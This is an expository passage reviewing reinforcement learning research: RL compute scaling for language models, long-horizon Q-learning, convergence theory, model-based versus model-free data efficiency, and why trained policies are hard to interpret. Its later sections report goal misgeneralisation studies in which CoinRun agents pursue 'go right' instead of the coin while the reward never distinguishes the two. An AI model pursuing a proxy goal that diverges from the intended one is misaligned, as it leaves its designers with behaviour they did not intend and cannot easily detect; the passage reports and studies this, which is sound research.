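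The two situations also share a weight, and raising it helps one skill and harms the other. Schaul and colleagues derive how fast the first skill changes:

rate of change of J₁ = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.3, this comes to 0.0162 − 0.0189 = −0.0027, so the weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves at a rate of 0.0693. The harm to the weaker skill fades only once the agent has nearly mastered the stronger one. By then the agent succeeds at the weaker skill so rarely that relearning is very slow, and total performance plateaus. In tests with eight skills, most runs hit several plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

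The problem disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each skill its own network or used a table, and also when the agent explored at random or learned from correct answers. It therefore comes from combining a shared network with data that the current policy generates, rather than directly from the lack of a model.

Such effects depend on how a game distributes its rewards, so Zheng and colleagues argue that an environment need not have a scaling law. Their own laws come from one algorithm and two games.

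### Ceilings in language-model training

When a language model trains on maths problems, its score is the share of answers it gets right. This can't exceed 100%, so progress must eventually slow down. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the growth with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

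Here R is the score after compute C, and R₀ is the score at the start. The three fitted parameters are A, the ceiling; C_mid, the compute at which the model reaches half its possible gain; and B, which sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's final recipe, the model reaches 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours (more than 11 years on a single chip), and the scores stayed close to the curve's prediction. They measured scores on problems held back from the training collection, so they didn't test whether the curve also predicts results on new kinds of problem.

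The run used ScaleRL, a recipe assembled from existing techniques. Other recipes levelled off at lower performance, sometimes for mundane reasons such as numerical error. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same word. The update uses the ratio of these probabilities, as in PPO, so small numerical differences distort it. Calculating the network's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated ScaleRL runs suggest an error of about 0.02 in such estimates, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

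Without this fix, someone fitting the curve might have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of the model or of reinforcement learning. Within the full ScaleRL recipe, however, the fix made little difference to the same model, though it helped a larger one. A fitted ceiling therefore applies to a whole recipe, and the effect of one component can depend on the others. Early results can also mislead, since training with small batches and short answers progressed faster at first but had a lower ceiling than training with larger batches and longer answers.

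It is also hard to tell from a short run whether performance is near a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two training runs with both the sigmoid and a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount. The two laws were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the runs were extended to almost twice the compute, the one on maths alone followed the log-linear law more closely, while the one on maths and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions up to that amount of compute were reliable for maths and for the average across benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning.

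The two laws give very different predictions when compute is well above C_mid. For example, at ten times C_mid, a sigmoid with B = 2 predicts 99% of the possible gain, while a straight line in log compute with the same height and slope at C_mid predicts 165%.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoid estimating a ceiling for this reason. They trained small language models to solve chess puzzles, and used the log-linear law because most of their runs were too short to level off. They could predict a model's score after reinforcement learning from how well it predicted human moves before that training. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning also grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

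A team must also decide how to divide its compute budget for reinforcement learning. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of problems per batch, answers per problem and updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million answers allows 4,096 updates with 8 answers per problem, or 64 updates with 512. The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off at around 512 for easier problems and at a lower number for harder ones.

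More answers per problem reduce noise and also seem to reduce interference between problems. The model at first solved some problems 30% to 60% of the time but ended up almost never solving them, because training on other problems had made it worse at them. With more answers per problem, progress was more even. The group notes that theory would favour more updates instead for a learner with a separate table entry for each problem.

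### Q-learning on long tasks

The scaling results above come from policy-gradient methods. Q-learning can reuse old data, so it would be more useful on real robots if it scaled as well. Park, Frans and colleagues tested whether it does in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), using four long simulated robot tasks, such as moving eight cubes and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. They gave the algorithms up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, and did not let them collect more.

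None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. One of the four only imitated the recorded behaviour. As the data grew, scores often stopped improving well below 100%. With a network 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, the methods did better on some tasks but still mastered none of the hardest. They could solve versions with fewer objects, so the type of data was probably not the obstacle.

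Park and colleagues blame the number of steps. Each update relies on the estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate carries back to the state before it, and from there to earlier states. Without discounting, an overestimate of 0.01 added at each step would make the value 1,000 steps from the goal 10 too high. Model-free learning therefore doesn't entirely avoid compounding errors.

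One experiment isolated the effect of long chains of estimates by using a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 observed rewards before relying on an estimate, which cuts the longest chain from 4,096 estimates to 64. Ordinary DQN's performance fell faster as the lock grew. Both versions had similar training errors, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, so a low training error doesn't guarantee that the values are right.

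Summing more rewards and splitting the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that pursues them also helped on the robot tasks. A method that combined both ideas made progress on all four tasks but didn't master them all. In the post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park puts the practical limit at roughly 100 meaningful decisions. Policy-gradient methods are less affected because they can estimate values from longer stretches of real rewards, though those estimates are noisier. The humanoids that learned to walk in 15 minutes were trained with relatives of Q-learning, but in walking it becomes clear within seconds whether a stride was good.

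Shortening the chain also has drawbacks. A sum of 64 recorded rewards includes the effects of any mistakes made after the first action, and these count against that action. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from short segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no randomness.

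*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step update and uses longer recordings only as a check. Acting optimally from the start should be worth at least as much, on average, as repeating a recorded sequence of actions and acting optimally afterwards. The method penalises value estimates that violate this rule. It beat both one-step learning and longer reward sums on a range of robot tasks, including the giant maze, where ordinary sums did worse as they grew longer.

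The rule holds on average, but the method applies it to single recordings, which biases its estimates when outcomes are random. In the corridor, a lucky run across the wet floor earns 0.9 from the entrance, while the true value of that route is 0.855. The penalty would push the estimate up towards 0.9, making the risky route look better than it is.

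## What does theory promise about learning without a model?

On the long combination lock, DQN's value estimates ended up far from the true values even though its training error was low. Chris Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table instead of a network converges to the true optimal values in any finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount below 1. The result holds if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and if the learning rates for each table entry sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

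The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy this condition. Their sum grows without limit, and their squares add up to about 1.64. With these rates, the entry for turning left at the fork is the average of all outcomes so far. If the rates shrink much faster, the updates may become too small to correct an early mistake. If the rate stays at 0.5, the entry never settles, because every run that gets stuck halves it.

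The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. Even at the fork, the robot needs about 76 left turns before the typical error of its average falls to 0.025, half the difference between the two routes.

### When states share a weight

The proof relies on each state having its own entry. Two states and one shared weight are enough to break it. Suppose the agent estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the second as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is 0. Both true values are therefore 0, and w = 0 would represent them exactly. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, updating only the first state gives:

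w ← w + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

Each update multiplies w by 1.08, so if w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after a hundred updates. The update moves the first state's value towards the second's, but the shared weight raises the second value twice as much, so the gap widens.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook calls the combination behind this failure the "deadly triad". It consists of function approximation (here the shared weight), bootstrapping (updating one estimate from another), and off-policy data (states appear in different proportions than under the policy the agent is learning about). Removing any one stops the growth in this example. With a separate table entry for each state, the first entry settles at 0.9 times the second. Without bootstrapping, the agent uses the actual return of 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9. With on-policy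 data, the agent updates the second state as often as the first. If the episode ends there without reward, that update multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the factor of 1.08.

In practice, Q-learning systems usually keep all three and add precautions, because reusing old data greatly reduces the amount of new experience they need. The MR.Q algorithm, from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), uses several of these precautions. One is to compute its targets with a target network, an older copy of the network that it refreshes only periodically. In the two-state example, a target network slows the growth of w but doesn't stop it. Between refreshes, w can rise to at most 1.8 times its value at the last refresh. If the target network is refreshed every hundred updates, w therefore grows by a factor of about 1.8 over those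 updates instead of 2,200.

MR.Q also trains two value functions, uses the lower of their estimates, and adds up several real rewards before bootstrapping. When Fujimoto and colleagues used only one reward before bootstrapping, the average Atari score fell by 0.70 on a scale where 1 is human level. Averaging the two estimates instead of taking the lower one made no clear difference.

These precautions don't restore the proof. Fujimoto and colleagues began with a theory of values that are linear in learned features, then changed the method so that the theory's guarantees no longer held. Undoing the changes lowered the average Atari score by 1.69.

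### A control problem with proofs

Policy-gradient methods don't have this problem in the same form, because they follow an estimate of the true gradient of the expected return. But they can stop at a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different policy would be better. Researchers have studied this risk on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of n numbers, the action u is a list of d numbers, and the next state is Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. Each step's cost is quadratic in x and u, and the aim is to minimise the total. Someone who knows A and B can calculate the best policy, which always has the form u = −Kx.

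Suppose the cleaning robot should stay on the centre line of its corridor. Its distance from the line is x, a sideways move of u takes it to x + u, and each step costs x² + u². Under the policy u = −Kx, every step multiplies the distance by 1 − K. Starting at distance 1, the total cost is:

C(K) = (1 + K²) / (1 − (1 − K)²)

This holds for K between 0 and 2. Outside that range the robot never settles on the line and the cost is infinite. The lowest cost is about 1.618, at K = 0.618. A model-free learner doesn't have the formula, but it can try slightly different values of K, measure the costs and move K in the direction that lowers them.

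Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that this kind of search reaches the optimum in any number of dimensions. The result isn't obvious, because with three or more state dimensions two controllers can both have finite costs while their average has an infinite one. The proof uses a property called gradient domination:

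C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ × ‖∇C(K)‖²

Here K* is the best controller and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so K is optimal and the search can't get stuck at a worse policy. The number of simulated runs the search needs is polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

The proof assumes that the starting states vary in every direction and that the first controller already has a finite cost. In the corridor, a robot that starts with K = 0 never corrects its position, so its cost is infinite. To give the search a useful starting point, someone has to supply a controller with finite cost, even if it performs poorly. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that some model-based methods don't need such a controller.

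### How much more data?

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares how much data the two approaches need. It starts with policy evaluation, where the controller is fixed and the task is to estimate its value function from one long run with random disturbances. The model-based method fits a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one, then calculates the value function from that matrix. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), fits the value function directly to the observed costs.

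In the limit of long runs, LSTD's expected squared error was always larger than the model-based method's. On one family of problems, the error after T steps shrinks as n²/T with the model-based method and no faster than n³/T with LSTD, so LSTD needs at least n times as much data for the same error, up to a constant. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can improve on the n² rate for this family.

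Counting equations roughly explains the factor. If the state has 20 numbers, each step gives the model-fitter 20 equations, one for each number in the next state. Each equation has its own 20 unknowns, so about 20 steps would be enough without noise. The value function has 210 unknowns, one for each product of two state numbers, and LSTD gets only one equation per step, so it would need about 210 steps.

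The comparison then turned to finding a good controller. Tu and Recht chose problems simple enough for policy gradient to converge, and considered N episodes of T steps. The last column gives the extra data that policy gradient needs, ignoring constants, for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 100:

| Method | Excess cost after N episodes | Data relative to fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 |
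| Policy gradient, simple baseline | T²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |
| Policy gradient, value-function baseline | Tdn²/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, advantage | d²n/N | 5 |

The calculation assumes that policy gradient has access to the exact value function or advantage, which a real learner would have to estimate. The choice of baseline matters far more here than the choice between model-based and model-free learning.

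A critic helps in other LQR settings too. Jin, Schmitt and Wen (2020), in *On the Analysis of Model-Free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, bounded the number of policy updates in terms of the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ). The bound grows as H⁷ for plain policy gradient but only as H for actor-critic, although each actor-critic update needs more data to train the critic.

All of these results assume that the world is linear. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but eventually do better, because errors in a model don't limit them. The LQR comparison can't test whether they eventually do better, since the fitted model has exactly the right form.

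The model's advantage also depends on using that form. Fujimoto and colleagues prove, following earlier work, that direct value learning and a linear model reach the same solution if both use the same features. In the LQR the features differ, because LSTD works with products of state numbers while the model predicts the state numbers themselves. The model gets its advantage from the knowledge that the state numbers follow a simple rule.

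### What a model-free learner may observe

The gap can be much larger than a factor of n. To prove this for all model-free algorithms at once, *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) defines an algorithm as model-free if it observes states only through the values that a chosen set of functions assigns to them. The functions can be candidate Q-functions, policies or both.

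Their hard problems work like a door with a row of switches. Suppose there are 20 switches and only one of the 2²⁰ settings, about a million, opens the door. The agent sets the switches one at a time and then tries the door. If the door stays shut, a lamp lights above every wrong switch. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the door and nothing otherwise.

A model-based learner that knows each lamp depends only on its own switch opens the door on its second try. After the first attempt fails, it reads the lamps to see which switches are wrong and flips them.

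The model-free learner is given the optimal Q-function for each of the million possible doors, one of which is correct. After a failed attempt, every Q-function is 0 whichever lamps are lit, because a shut door earns nothing. Before that, the Q-functions depend only on the switches the agent has already set. The learner therefore can't tell one wrong switch from twenty and has to try settings one by one, about half a million on average. Each extra switch doubles that number.

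Sun and colleagues also show how to avoid this limit. If the set includes Q-functions for other rewards, such as one that pays when the seventh lamp is off, the learner can infer the lamps' states from the Q-functions' values and needs only a few attempts. The model-based learner relies on a strong assumption, because someone must first specify which parts of the state affect which.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that every practical model-free agent would fail, but it identifies a real weakness. A DQN could receive the lamps as input, but its update after a failed attempt would use only the reward of 0. It would learn that the attempt earned no reward, but not which switches to change.

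With a table, the definition restricts nothing, because the set can include a function for each state that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The known bounds also show little difference between model-based and model-free methods. Tu and Recht summarise the results up to 2019 for S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total. The best model-based methods had a regret of about √(H²SAT), which matches the theoretical minimum, and the best Q-learning variant had about √(H³SAT). Q-learning would therefore need H times as many steps to reach the same average loss per step, regardless of the number of states. In 2020 Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji removed this factor for long enough runs with a more elaborate Q-learning variant. A model therefore saves a lot of data only when the environment has structure that the model can exploit, such as linear motion or independent switches.

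### Some planners have the same limit

Having a model isn't always enough. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*, proved an exponential lower bound that covers Q-learning, policy gradient and planners that use tree search. The bound holds even if the algorithm can return to any state it has visited and try another action. The proof assumes that the algorithm can judge a new state only through functions that treat all the state's coordinates alike, as an untrained neural network does on average.

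In these problems, chance sends the agent down one of two branches. On the left, its actions have no effect, and it ends in a rewarding state a third of the time. On the right, it controls where it goes, but only one of exponentially many end states is rewarding. Random actions almost never reach that state, and the rewards on the left don't help the agent find it because they don't depend on what the agent does.

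A different kind of learner, proposed by Pinon and colleagues, can use the left branch to identify a successful end state. It acts at random and takes the best end state it has seen as its goal. It then learns to predict which action it took from the current state and the final state. To choose an action, it makes the same prediction with the goal as the final state. The method needs only polynomially many samples and, unlike the algorithm of Sun and colleagues, doesn't need to know the family of problems in advance.

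The researchers also tested neural-network versions, in which the goal-directed learner trained on 1,000 episodes while PPO and a form of Q-learning trained on 50,000. As the episodes grew longer, both model-free methods soon failed, but the goal-directed learner kept succeeding at much greater lengths. It learns from where its actions lead, whether or not they earn reward. A tree-search planner also computes where its actions lead, but if it uses only the value of each outcome, it discards the same information as a Q-learner.

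### Data efficiency on shared benchmarks

Benchmarks test whether these differences matter for the agents people build. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are two common model-based reference points. DreamerV3 learns a world model that reconstructs the agent's observations, and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. TD-MPC2 predicts only a compressed description of the state and uses those predictions to plan before each action. *VIGOR* (2026) found that TD-MPC2 was more data-efficient than DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks.

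MR.Q uses the training signals of model-based methods. Part of its network learns to predict the reward, a compressed description of the next state and whether the episode will end. Q-learning then uses the resulting features. Fujimoto and colleagues call MR.Q model-free because it never plans with these predictions or generates imagined trajectories from them, though they acknowledge that it blurs the boundary between model-free and model-based methods.

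They tested it on 118 tasks, with ten runs per task and the same settings throughout. Two of the benchmarks come from the DeepMind Control suite (DMC), a set of simulated robot tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Steps per run | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 5 | 1 million | TD7 (model-free), slightly ahead of MR.Q |
| DMC, body sensors | 28 | 500,000 | MR.Q |
| DMC, camera images | 28 | 500,000 | MR.Q |
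| Atari | 57 | 2.5 million | DreamerV3 |

DreamerV3 beat MR.Q on Atari with 40 times as many parameters, but it failed to learn the dog and humanoid tasks in DMC. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed MR.Q's prediction tasks and trained its features only on values, its average Atari score fell by 0.78. They suggest that a model may help on these benchmarks mainly through the features the network learns, rather than through planning. Predicting the next state also lets MR.Q learn from information that a plain value update discards. MR.Q still isn't equipped for tasks that are hard to explore, like the door with the switches.

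How an agent makes these predictions matters. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *NASDAQ* that a few measurements with large ranges dominated the training of an older model-free agent that predicts raw observations. That agent scored 66 on a task with a running dog, against 300 for MR.Q. Their own agent rescales the observations first, and across 87 tasks it matched or beat DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q with much less training time. Even without its prediction tasks, it was only slightly behind the best prediction-based agent on tasks with sensor readings instead of images. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to prediction may therefore come from simpler choices, such as how they scale the inputs.

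The lead keeps changing between model-free and model-based methods. In May 2026, *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) introduced a model-free successor to MR.Q that beat it on every benchmark tested. The same month, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) reported in *EfficientTDMPC* that their model-based agent had the best data efficiency so far on DMC and a set of humanoid tasks. The agent averages its plans over several learned models to reduce the influence of an error in any one of them, and it matched its predecessor's final performance with 57% fewer steps.

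*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that model-based methods do better when experience is scarce or expensive. That is a fair description of how they compare with older model-free methods, but it is much less certain against agents like MR.Q. In the Atari game Alien, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports 320 points for PPO, 925 for DQN and 4,838 for DreamerV3, each after 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play. The paper's own agent, which adds model-based features to model-free learning, scored 2,834. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes a stricter Atari test that allows only about two hours of play.

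### Differences between random seeds

Many of these comparisons are also less certain than the averages make them look, because two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different policies if they use different random seeds. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions.

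The size of the effect depends on the task, and learning a model evidently doesn't remove it. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TD-MPC2, which learns a model, scored 915 out of 1,000 on a running task, with an interval of 913 to 918. On a task in which a simulated dog has to stand, it scored 443, with an interval of 200 to 680.

With few seeds, a higher average may be due to chance. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports 147 points for its own method and 134 for Dreamer on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. But the standard deviations over three seeds and ten test episodes were 101 and 91, so the result doesn't show which method is better. Liu and colleagues used five seeds and treated two agents as tied on a one-legged hopping task, although one averaged 2,853 and the other 2,699. The 95% interval for the higher average ran from 1,837 to 3,637.

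Single runs vary more than the confidence interval for their average, even when that interval is narrow. DreamerV3's average score of 4,838 in Alien has a 95% interval of 3,863 to 5,813 over ten seeds. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run typically differs from the average by about 1,600 points. The δ in a PAC guarantee limits the chance of an unlucky training run, but nobody has proved a useful limit of this kind for networks like these. A team therefore has to train several policies and test each one.

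## Why is a trained policy hard to interpret?

Test runs show what a policy does in the situations a team thought to try. To predict what it will do in others, the team needs to know why it acts as it does, but little in a model-free policy explains this directly.

### What a planner can answer

Suppose the cleaning robot plans with an explicit model, and its owner wants to know why it turned left at the fork. The planner's records show that left is faster but riskier, and that its expected return is slightly higher with the chosen discount. If the owner thinks getting stuck is far worse than arriving late, an engineer can see that the reward or the discount needs changing.

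*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a general way to explain why a planner didn't choose some other action. The planner follows its plan up to the disputed step, takes the action the person suggests, and plans again from there. Comparing the two plans shows what the alternative would lose. In one example, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did so to prepare for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network, so the action would have seemed pointless to someone who looked only at the afternoon.

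Planners can be hard to understand too. Many choose actions using rules of thumb that Fox and colleagues acknowledge mean little to non-specialists. And an explanation based on a model is only as accurate as the model.

A policy network in the same robot might output only "left 70%, right 30%". It makes no separate prediction of where either turn leads and has no description of what counts as success. Engineers can add predictions afterwards. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposes explaining why an agent took one action instead of another by comparing what each would lead to.

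Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested a related idea on a DreamerV3 agent, which already has a world model. They trained a second model to run backwards and generate an image of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the action a user expected. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed objects in a simulated kitchen, and seventy people watched the agent fail to make coffee and tried to identify the cause. Those who also saw the generated images understood the policy significantly better. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agent to one layout, which probably made its failures easier to explain than those of a more flexible agent.

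### The reward isn't part of the policy

The return scales each policy-gradient update, but the finished network doesn't contain the reward function. Deleting the reward function after training would not change how the policy acts.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, even if they have nothing to do with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. Convergence theorems like the one for tabular Q-learning show that the reward determines the final policy, but Turner points out that they require more thorough exploration than any real agent achieves.

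Turner also predicts in the essay that trained agents won't come to value reward for its own sake. This is a separate, more speculative claim, and he had not yet analysed language models, which start reinforcement learning after extensive training on text. The narrower point, that knowing the reward function isn't enough to know what a policy has learned to do, follows from the algorithm.

### A coin at the end of every level

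*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

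The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different goal. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either goal.

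The problem may not show in the score. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent still got the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that only made random rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the agent's score hardly changed when the coin was invisible.

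The 100,000 original training levels differed in many ways, but not in the coin's position. Varying that position largely fixed the behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the tests. When Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

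It is also difficult to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or to reach the wall at the end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 runs and went through it every time, which supports the first explanation. But the critic, which was trained alongside the policy and shared part of its network, assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An engineer who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly concluded that the agent was aiming for the wall.

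Here, an agent's "goal" is a description of its behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. They also show that the problem occurs outside reinforcement learning, citing an image classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background.

### How much variety is enough?

Even a training set that distinguishes the two goals may not be enough to ensure that a policy learns the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A policy that always runs to the corner then falls short of the best policy by at most 0.01 on average. If training is accurate only to within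 0.01, it can produce either policy, and both would satisfy a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01.

In their experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be informative to avoid goal misgeneralisation in two of three small grid games, and about 1% in the third. The researchers also tried a method that trains the policy most on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return. They proved that an ideal version would prevent goal misgeneralisation if it could train on informative levels and receive the right reward there. In practice, the method succeeded in the cheese maze when 1% of levels were informative. But in a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible return from experience and its estimates were inaccurate.

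Designers can't easily guess which feature an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most of these agents had trained on one object and then on another, and features of the first object still influenced them afterwards.

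The agents' choices were largely predictable, however. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to an Elo rating. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. A simple model of the training history also predicted the choices well. Behaviour in new situations can therefore follow a pattern that observers can learn, at least in small mazes with a few shapes and colours.

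### Highlighting the inputs that matter

A popular way to explain a policy that acts on images is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the policy's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used version that blurs a small region of the screen, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this across the screen produces the map.

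Suppose a policy for Breakout, the game of knocking out bricks with a ball and paddle, gives "left" a score of 2.0 and "right" a score of 0.5. If blurring the ball changes these to 0.8 and 1.1, the squared changes add up to 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8. If blurring a distant brick lowers only the first score, to 1.9, the total is 0.01. The map would show the ball brightly and the brick hardly at all. Other methods calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, or cover whole objects instead of blurring regions.

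It is easy to infer too much from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations using versions of Atari games whose scenes they could edit. One was the well-known idea that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, and if the agent had learned a general concept of tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the researchers moved it sideways. Instead, its brightness varied with its position, even when they moved the ball and paddle to match. Because the experiment didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, it is stronger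 evidence against using the map to support the explanation than against the idea that the agent aims at some tunnels.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was almost always bright on the saliency map. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered how much reward the agent earned, often because it died early, yet the display's brightness on the map followed nearly the same pattern. The map correctly marked the display as important, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score or what would happen if the number changed.

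The third explanation was that the Amidar agent notices enemies when they come close. The researchers had the impression that nearby enemies were brighter, but when they measured 1,000 frames, they found at most a weak relationship between brightness and distance. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect.

These tests cover two games and one type of agent, but they show a general weakness. Blurring part of a screen creates an image that could never occur in the game, so the network may respond to the blur itself. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, which researchers should then test by changing the game.

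### Where the difficulty comes from

Several causes of opacity occur together in a typical deep reinforcement learning agent, but they have different remedies:

| Cause | Where else it occurs | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| A large network with shared weights | Any deep network, such as an image classifier | Smaller policies, or tools for studying networks |
| No explicit model or goal | A model-free Q-table | A separate model and reward function |
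| Consequences many steps later | Planners | Comparing whole sequences of actions |

A trained policy is hard to interpret partly because of its size. The network in Langosco's mazes has 3.5 million parameters, according to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). A concept such as "coin" may also be spread over many units, each of which contributes to other concepts, so a single weight rarely has a meaning of its own.

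Model-free learning makes a policy harder to interpret because there is no separate model or goal to inspect. A model-based agent could also learn from the CoinRun levels that reward comes from reaching the right-hand end rather than from collecting the coin. But if it had a separate reward predictor, engineers could show it a coin in the middle of a level and read off the predicted reward. With only a policy, they have to watch what the agent does or study its network. The advantage is smaller for agents like DreamerV3, which have a world model but still choose actions with a policy network.

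Long sequences of actions make any decision-maker harder to explain, as the transformer example shows. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning is generally harder to interpret than supervised learning. Another is that actions and states depend on each other, so an action that looks odd in one frame may make sense only because of where it takes the agent.

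Behaviour alone can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may miss its goal even when it acts sensibly, because its internal representation of its surroundings is wrong. This is one reason researchers try to decode this representation from a network's activations.

### Readable policies or tested explanations

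In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models when the stakes are high, instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. In reinforcement learning, an interpretable policy could be a decision tree or a list of rules. If the CoinRun agent's policy had been a readable list of rules for running and jumping to the right, an engineer could have noticed that none of them mentioned the coin, without having to think of testing the agent with the coin moved. This only works if the rules use concepts such as "coin" and "enemy", since a rule about thousands of separate pixels would be no easier to read than a network.

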